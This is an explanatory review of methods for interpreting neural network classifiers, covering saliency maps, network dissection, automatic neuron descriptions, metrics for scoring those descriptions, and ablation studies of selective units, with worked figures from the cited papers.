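# Interpreting neural networks and explaining classifier predictions: methods, evidence and scientific criteria

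## Neural networks, classifiers and what counts as an explanation

Interpretability is the study of how trained machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs, with the aim of explaining this in a way people can follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as the ability to explain or present a model "in understandable terms to a human", and added that explanation still lacked a formal definition. Most of the work concerns neural networks. Engineers choose a network's shape and training procedure, but the procedure sets the thousands or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace attempts to interpret neural networks back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton found that neurons in a network had come to encode recognisable properties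 of the concepts in its training data. Work on interpreting large networks followed in the 2010s, almost as soon as they became useful for recognising images.

### A small image classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. *Training a Classifier*, a tutorial for the widely used programming library PyTorch, builds one that sorts photographs into ten classes: plane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's only input is 3,072 numbers.

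It processes them in stages, called layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before. The first layer is convolutional and has six filters, each a block of 5 × 5 × 3 adjustable numbers called weights. The layer places a filter over the top left corner of the picture, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant. Then it shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits into the picture at 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 × 28 map, called a channel, with high values where the picture matches the filter's pattern. The six filters produce six channels. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) show that after training, first-layer filters often match edges at a certain angle or pairs of opposing colours. Filters in deeper layers tend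 to match larger structures such as eyes or letters.

After the first layer, the tutorial's network replaces every negative number with zero (an operation called ReLU) and halves the width and height of each map by keeping only the largest number in every 2 × 2 block. A second convolutional layer turns the six channels into sixteen, and the same two operations follow. The result is sixteen 5 × 5 maps, or 400 numbers. The last three layers have 120, 84 and 10 neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer.

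A unit is a component of a network that outputs a single number or map, such as a neuron in the last three layers or a channel in the first two. Its activation is its output for a given input. A new photograph changes the activations but not the weights. Since 2021, a different design, the transformer, has largely displaced convolutional networks in computer vision, but it also has layers, units and activations.

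The ten neurons of the final layer correspond to the ten classes. Their activations are the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. To turn scores into probabilities, a classifier usually applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three classes, in which a classifier scores a photograph of a cat 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier assigns 87% to the wrong class, so a high probability does not guarantee a correct prediction.

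Training reduces such errors. The loss measures the error on one example, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. For the cat it is −ln(0.13), or 2.04. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over ten classes would have a loss of about 2.3. The tutorial's training program takes four labelled photographs at a time, computes the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower it. During two passes through the training photographs, the average loss fell from 2.14 to 1.28. The trained network correctly classified 54% of 10,000 photographs outside the training set, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 83% on ships and 29% on cats.

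This network has about 62,000 weights and constants. Anyone who runs the tutorial can print all of them, along with every activation for every photograph. It is harder to find an accurate description of the computation that is short enough for a person to follow.

### Two questions about a trained network

One of the first four test photographs in the tutorial shows a ship that the network labels as a truck. We can ask which pixels in that photograph raised the truck score. We can also ask what a particular channel in the second layer does, for this photograph or any other. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) distinguish these as questions of where and what. Saliency maps, which shade an image according to how much each pixel mattered to the output, address where in the image the decisive evidence lies. Their own method,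 network dissection, addresses what each unit responds to by matching units to concepts that people can name.

Answering one question does not answer the other. As Barez and colleagues put it, methods that score inputs identify which inputs matter but leave out the computation that links them to the output. A saliency map might show that the decisive pixels lie along the hull of the ship without showing whether the network treated the hull as a trailer, a road or a patch of grey. Conversely, a researcher might establish that a channel responds to wheels, but that channel may have been inactive on the photograph of the ship, or later layers may have given it almost no weight in the truck score.

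The two groups of researchers also use the word "feature" differently. Researchers who explain a classifier's predictions usually mean an input feature, which is a part of what the model receives, such as a loan applicant's income or age, a pixel in an image, or a word in a text. Researchers who study the inside of a network mean a learned feature, which is a pattern that the network has come to represent through one unit or a combination of units.

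Even in the second usage, "feature" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to a component of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind have long distinguished these as the vehicle of a representation (the thing that carries the information) and its content (what the information is about). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, avoid this ambiguity by defining a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the model's internal representation, and treating its meaning as a separate question for experiment. The distinction matters because "the network has a wheel feature" can mean that some unit is active when wheels are present, or that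 the network uses that unit to register wheels, and the second claim needs much more evidence.

### Explaining one decision or a whole model

A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for one input, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application as an example of a local explanation, and the key features that govern the formation of galaxies as an example of a global one. They suggest that someone who must justify a decision wants a local explanation, while a scientist, or an auditor looking for bias, wants a global one.

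An explanation of one prediction often doesn't hold for the model as a whole. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes a loan model in which income is enough to explain one applicant's result, because anyone with the same income would probably get the same decision at any age. Across all applicants, income alone may explain little if the outcome usually depends on how several features combine. An explanation of a single unit is general in that it covers many inputs, but it describes only one part of the model and may reveal little about the whole.

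Most methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. LIME, for example, fits a simple surrogate model to the behaviour of a complex one near a single input. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly. A linear loan model multiplies each value in an applicant's file by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score, so the sum itself explains a refusal. Readers can also follow the branches of a short decision tree. The advantage of such models is that the explanation is the model's own calculation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) attributes the field's focus on post-hoc methods to the fact that opaque models often outperform readable ones.

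Readability also comes in degrees. A decision tree with 10,000 branches is harder to read than one with five, and Doshi-Velez and Kim asked early on whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Some researchers had taken those weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

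### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many papers conflated the two, often without naming either.

A classifier of horses shows how far apart they can be. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed a saliency map for a photograph of a horse and found that the most important region was a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. As an account of how to recognise a horse this is absurd. It was faithful all the same. When the researchers erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it output "horse". Roughly one fifth of the horse photographs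 in that benchmark carried such a tag, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), and Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that neither organisers nor participants had noticed for years. The tag was a spurious cue: an input feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. (The classifier was of an older type. A neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared with it relied on the horses themselves.)

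A second program could ignore the classifier and draw a neat outline around the horse in every photograph. Most people would prefer its maps, which would look plausible but give a false account of how this classifier makes its predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe existing systems similar to that program, in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies reasons for a model's decisions. This training encourages the generator to produce plausible explanations, but does not make them reflect how the model reached its decisions. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The stakes are similar in other settings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a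 clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the source of an error, and American lenders, who must by law give an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal.

Human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation matches how the model works, because someone who could tell would hardly need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would perform better, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output.

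Training a model to produce plausible explanations may not make it rely on the right evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds with added spurious cues, such as a coloured square in the corner. Penalising the model for saliency outside the clothing raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average and did not reliably improve faithfulness. Changing the training pictures, for instance by masking out the background, raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points.

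Faithfulness is difficult to measure partly because definitions differ on what an explanation must be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour on a particular input. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps, so a description of their behaviour fits both, but a description of the steps fits only one. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, and Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Any explanation simpler than the model also loses some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which model and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

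### Kinds of evidence

The evidence about units and explanations comes from seven kinds of work, and much of the dispute in the field, including the proposals for scientific standards, concerns claims that go beyond what their kind of evidence can support. Observational studies record activations over many inputs and can establish what a unit's activity goes along with. Interventions such as ablation, which switches a unit off, test whether the output depends on that unit. Joshi and colleagues caution that the result covers only that change on the inputs tested and does not single out the unit as the mechanism. Proofs can settle what an explanation method must do, or cannot do, for every model that meets stated assumptions. In tests with a known answer, researchers scramble a network's weights or plant a cue in its training data, then check whether the method registers the change. Deletion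 scoring removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output moves, which gives evidence about whether those inputs mattered to the model. Experiments with people can determine whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's output or catch its mistakes. Records of use are needed to show what doctors, lenders and courts do with explanations outside the laboratory.

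## Observing what individual units respond to

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run thousands of inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If the top fifteen photographs all show bicycle wheels, the unit's activation is probably related to wheels. Most automatic methods still begin this way.

The photographs that activate a unit most show only a small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, and measured how this changed the network's performance on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top tenth of photographs accounted for 31%. Weaker activations can also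 come from quite different things. One channel was most active on snow and skiing but responded less strongly to dog-like animals, which its top 15 images would not reveal.

### Synthesized images

Activation maximization constructs an image that strongly activates a unit instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats these two steps many times. Researchers usually add constraints that make the image look more natural, and they call the result a feature visualization.

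In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network whose feature visualizations are wrong. They took two units from the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, one for feathers and one for donuts. Then they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and a new unit that copies the feather unit on photographs and the donut unit on synthetic images. Activation maximization starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph along the way, so it produces an image of a donut for the new unit, although the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. The researchers did the same to every unit in the last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

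A company might use such a circuit to mislead an auditor, but ordinary networks don't contain one, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If the visualization of the cat unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for visualizations differed from those for photographs of the same class about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch thus extended into middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. A synthetic cat could have strange textures and still give the right idea of what the unit responds to, but those textures would explain a mismatch only in the earliest layers.

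Activation maximization searches for the input that activates a unit most, but finding that input gives very little information about how the unit responds to others. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for any non-constant unit, another possible unit reaches its maximum and minimum at the same inputs but behaves very differently in between. Someone who knows only those two inputs cannot reliably tell whether a new image will bring the activation closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses, always alongside real images, but not to confirm them.

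### Network dissection

Network dissection replaces the judgement of a person looking at pictures with a measurement over a whole dataset. Bau and colleagues (2020) applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and hangars.

They first ran photographs from outside the training set through the network and found, for each unit, the value that its activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images. The positions above this threshold are the unit's active region. (A unit's map is coarser than the photograph, so they enlarged it to the same size by interpolation.) Next, they used a segmentation model, a separate network that labels every pixel, to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears in the same photographs. The marked area is the concept's mask. Then they compared each unit with each concept by intersection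 over union:

IoU = (area in both the active region and the mask) ÷ (area in either one)

Suppose a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, the mask for "tree" covers 300, and they share 80. The union is 320 pixels, so the IoU is 80/320, or 25%. The researchers totaled the shared area and the union over the whole dataset, so a chance match in one photograph has little influence. They labeled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU and counted the unit as a concept detector if that IoU was at least 4%.

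The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. These figures count distinct concepts, and several units often matched the same one, such as "airplane" or "head". Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts (25). The training data contained no object labels, but some of the scene classes, such as airfields and hangars, often include airplanes, and the network developed an airplane detector.

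A cut-off of 4% looks very low. Even that airplane detector, unit 150, has an IoU of only 9.0%. Yet Bau and colleagues could use it on its own to classify airplanes. They took photographs from ImageNet, recorded the unit's highest activation anywhere in each one, and classified the photograph as an airplane if that value exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing scores 50%.)

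The two figures are compatible because IoU measures how closely a unit's active region matches the pixels a concept covers, while the classification rule uses one number per photograph. A unit that responds strongly to the tail of every airplane and to some of the sky behind it will have a low IoU, but may still be an excellent sign that an airplane is present. The fixed threshold also limits the IoU of rare concepts, because it makes every unit's active region cover 1% of all positions. If airplanes covered 0.2% of the pixels, a unit's IoU for airplanes could not exceed 20%, even if its active region included every airplane pixel.

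Neither figure means that unit 150 responds only to airplanes. If the rule is right for 85.6% of airplane photographs and 85.6% of all others, it wrongly accepts about 14% of the others. Because airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, only about one accepted photograph in 85 would then show an airplane. "Airplane detector" is a reasonable name for a unit that responds much more to airplanes than to most things, but readers can easily take the name to mean more than that.

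Labels also depend on the available vocabulary. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used an earlier version with 1,197 concepts and asked people whether its labels fitted the fifteen image patches that most activated each unit. They included only units that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the vocabulary had few words for the simple colours and textures that such units respond to. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

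### The rotation test

Almost any pattern of activity might match a concept when there are more than a thousand to choose from. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Network Dissection* (2017) by mixing the units together.

In a layer with two units, A for trees and B for cars, the test replaces them with two new units, (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The new pair carries the same information, because A and B can be recovered from it, but neither new unit corresponds to trees or cars alone. This replacement rotates the space of possible activations by 45 degrees. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, a rotation should change which concepts appear but not how many.

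The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller falls. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts with a detector fell in both.

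The rotation didn't make the representation less useful for classification, because the later layers can undo it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained those layers from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones. A network can therefore classify equally well whether or not people can label its units, so its accuracy doesn't show how interpretable it is.

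I think this is the best purely observational evidence that individual units are worth labelling, because mixing the units greatly reduced the number of matches even though the concepts, threshold and images stayed the same.

The comparison of individual units with random mixtures of units rules out the idea that anything will match some concept in a large vocabulary. The experiment tested only random mixtures, so some carefully chosen mixture might match concepts even better than individual units do.

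### Descriptions in words

Network dissection can only choose from its list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced a method called MILAN that writes its own phrases. They showed people the 15 image regions that activate a unit most, asked what the regions had in common, and collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven vision models. With these they trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to use a description d for a given set of regions E, and another to estimate how likely a person is to use d for any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the phrase with the highest value of

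log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term penalises phrases that would fit almost any unit. The method can produce labels as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". On four networks it had not been trained on, its descriptions agreed with people's more closely than network dissection's did. But it also described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes produced general phrases like "similar color patterns".

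*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can estimate how well any image fits any text. To label a unit, the method first scores how well each image in a collection fits each of 20,000 common English words. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores across the images best match those activations, giving most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly. The method labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. In a check of 500 randomly chosen units, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%.

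*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was highly active (a token is a word or a piece of one) and wrote a short description. To score the description, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 with new excerpts but without the activations, and had it predict how active the neuron would be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0.

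Most of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.33%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said in its announcement that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Some neurons may have no good short description, because they respond to several unrelated things or to something people have no word for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger et al., 2023) later audited the descriptions and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

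The procedure spread anyway, and became cheaper to run. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated by a fine-tuned model of only 8 billion parameters. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Researchers also began to describe the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that represent a model's activations using a few features from a very large set. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, provides an open pipeline for this.

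By 2026, automatic description had become a routine step in research on other questions. For example, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) takes up to five top samples for each feature, prompts a model once for a one-sentence description, and has a model check the description against random samples and further samples that activate the feature. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the details of such pipelines account for most of the variation in scores.

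Newer methods try to test a description before accepting it. *SAGE* (2026) uses an AI agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, designs inputs to test them, and revises them based on the resulting activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of a neuron with several roles tends to be vague, and so uses several agents. Such agents are hard to evaluate. Evaluators often check whether an agent reproduces a published analysis by human researchers, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may have memorised the analysis, or that the analysis may be incomplete.

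Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test descriptions of vision units with generated pictures. Their method first discards units whose strongest activations are barely above their usual level. For each remaining unit, it groups the 20 images that activate the unit most strongly, proposes concepts for each group, and generates pictures of those concepts. For one unit it proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of curly coats activated the unit 98% of the time and pictures of beards only 26%, so the method rejected the beard description. Across one layer of ResNet-50, pictures of the concepts the method chose activated their units 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect.

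### Scoring a description

All these methods need a score for how well a description fits, and the choice of score can determine which description ranks highest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary "pet neuron". The neuron receives six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active on the first three. Recall is the share of the active pictures that show the described concept. Precision is the share of the pictures showing the concept on which the neuron is active. IoU is the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

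| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, although both are too narrow. Only IoU is highest for the correct description, "pet", alone.

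Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images measures only recall, because the raters never see images that fit the label but don't activate the unit. The label "animal" could pass every such test for a unit that responds only to dogs.

Oikarinen and colleagues bring 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework, NeuronEval. Each method uses two lists with one entry per input. The first records how active the unit was, and the second records whether, or how strongly, the concept was present. A metric computes a score from the two lists. With the methods in this common form, they could compare 18 metrics by changing the second list and checking whether each score changed.

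The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds false labels until the concept has twice as many labels, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. The researchers ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealised units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every test.

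Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall as the activation threshold varies). Recall never fell in the extra labels test. Ordinary accuracy failed both tests, mainly because most units are rarely active. If a unit is active on 10 images out of 10,000, the correct description has an accuracy of 100%. With ten false labels added, the accuracy is still 99.9%, although half of the labels are now wrong. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

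Passing is a minimum requirement, and the researchers still have reservations about cosine similarity because it is sensitive to a unit's average activation. In a second comparison, they tested how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and correlation did best.

The simulation score for GPT-4's descriptions is a correlation, which Bills and colleagues calculated on a mix of highly activating and random excerpts. With this kind of sampling, correlation failed the extra labels test. The score fell for only 60% of real units, compared with almost 100% under uniform sampling. Such a sample has too few excerpts that contain the concept but leave the neuron inactive to show that a description is too broad. EleutherAI describes a similar problem with a feature that is active on "stop" only in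 certain contexts. A simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. Some of the roughly 1,000 descriptions that scored above 0.8 are therefore probably too broad.

Tests with generated images err in the other direction, by accepting labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it every time, so the label "black cat" will pass. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues report is a form of precision and has this weakness. Their 86% is good evidence that the proposed concepts activate the units, but it gives little information about what else activates them.

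### Chance matches and unused information

Anyone who searches hundreds of units will find some that look relevant by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this with a statistical procedure for selecting units. The procedure arranges the units of a layer in a tree, so that units with strongly correlated values share a branch. It first tests whether the layer as a whole carries information about the outcome. It then tests whether each branch carries information that the rest of the layer lacks, and continues down a branch only if the branch passes. The significance thresholds limit the probability of making any false selection in the tree.

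The researchers applied the procedure to a network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible that stretch of DNA is in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. The procedure selected 112 of 352 units, with at most a 2.5% chance of any false selection. Several of the selected units in the first layer matched the known binding patterns of proteins that regulate genes in the corresponding cell types. For this analysis, the researchers scored units by their estimated contribution to the output, because activations alone don't measure that contribution.

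A simulation in the same paper shows the difference. The researchers inserted 32 short patterns into random DNA sequences and built a network with one unit to detect each pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affected the outcome, but the network's output used only eight of the sixteen corresponding units. The procedure selected only from those eight when it worked from estimated contributions to the output, but when it worked from activations, it also selected units that the output ignored. Selecting the ignored units was reasonable, since all sixteen carried information about the outcome.

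Network dissection and the automatic descriptions have the same limit, because they also rely on activations. A high IoU or an accurate description can show what a unit encodes, but not whether the network uses it or for what purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would be accurate in either case, and also if later layers ignored the neuron.

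## Testing a unit's role by removing, activating or swapping it

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by changing the unit's activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value, usually zero. Forced activation sets it to a high value, even if nothing in the input would normally activate the unit. Swapping replaces the unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. The weights stay the same in all three cases.

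Swapping a unit's activation allows the most specific predictions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a language model that correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, inserting its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Ablating the neuron might also make the answer wrong, but this would be less specific evidence because many other kinds of damage might do the same.

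The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Some of the networks in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Setting units to zero damaged these networks less than setting them to their average activation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common interventions on a single scale. Their language models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is a on the true statement and b on the false one, with midpoint m, then setting it to v while the model reads the true statement is a dose of

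λ = 2(v − m) ÷ (a − b)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is a full swap. If the activations are 6 and 2, their midpoint is 4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(0 − 4) ÷ 4, or −2. "Zero ablation" would therefore reverse this neuron's signal at twice the strength of a swap, rather than erase it.

### The dispute over selective units

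A unit that responds to only one class looks as if it should matter more than a unit that responds to everything. Morcos and colleagues tested this using a measure called class selectivity. They found the class on which a unit had its highest average activation, μ_max, and its average activation on all other classes, μ_rest, and calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit scores 0.5 if its average activation is 3 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the rest. It scores 0 if its average activation is the same for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

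Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time in three image classifiers and compared the damage with the units' selectivity scores. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this effect, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods such as activation maximization might mislead people by focusing on single units. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features.

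Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring how ablating a unit affects accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they ablated a unit that responded mainly to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

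The test set has 200 photographs of each of the 365 classes, so overall accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even if a network went from recognising every photograph in a class to recognising none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365, or 0.27 points. The AlexNet correctly classified about 46 fewer photographs of youth hostels and 30 fewer of bedrooms, out of 73,000 photographs in the test set.

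The largest of 365 drops will be sizeable partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement on random mixtures of units, using the same kind of rotation as in the test of network dissection. Removing a random mixture reduced performance on the worst-hit class less than removing a real unit did. Concept labels also helped to predict which class would be hit hardest. A simple classifier trained on each unit's IoU with 1,198 concepts picked the correct class for 38.7% of the units in two networks excluded from its training, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

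The two groups agree on the measurements. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

Ablation can't settle whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because it removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

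loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity during training, and a positive α rewards it. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was the same as without the penalty, and stronger penalties reduced it further. A CIFAR-10 network lost only about two points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the weakest setting, and stronger rewards eventually reduced it to about 25%.

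The networks might have moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units, where the penalty would miss it. The most selective combinations that Leavitt and Morcos could find also became less selective, although those in the last two convolutional layers hardly changed.

So an image classifier can do without much of the class selectivity it would normally learn. A network that has developed a bed unit can still depend on it, even if a differently trained network would manage without one. Class selectivity is also a poor substitute for network dissection's labels. A unit that responds to every bed will be active on bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it could be an excellent bed detector with a modest selectivity score.

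### Removing the units a class depends on

Bau and colleagues moved from single units to groups. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much ablating each one reduced accuracy on the training photographs. They then ablated whole groups and tested the network on new photographs. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
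|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network's accuracy on ski resorts was 31.4 points above chance, and removing 20 units eliminated 27.9 of those points. The other 492 units contributed little to this class, although they were necessary for nearly everything else the network did. The pattern was similar on average over the 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units left an accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

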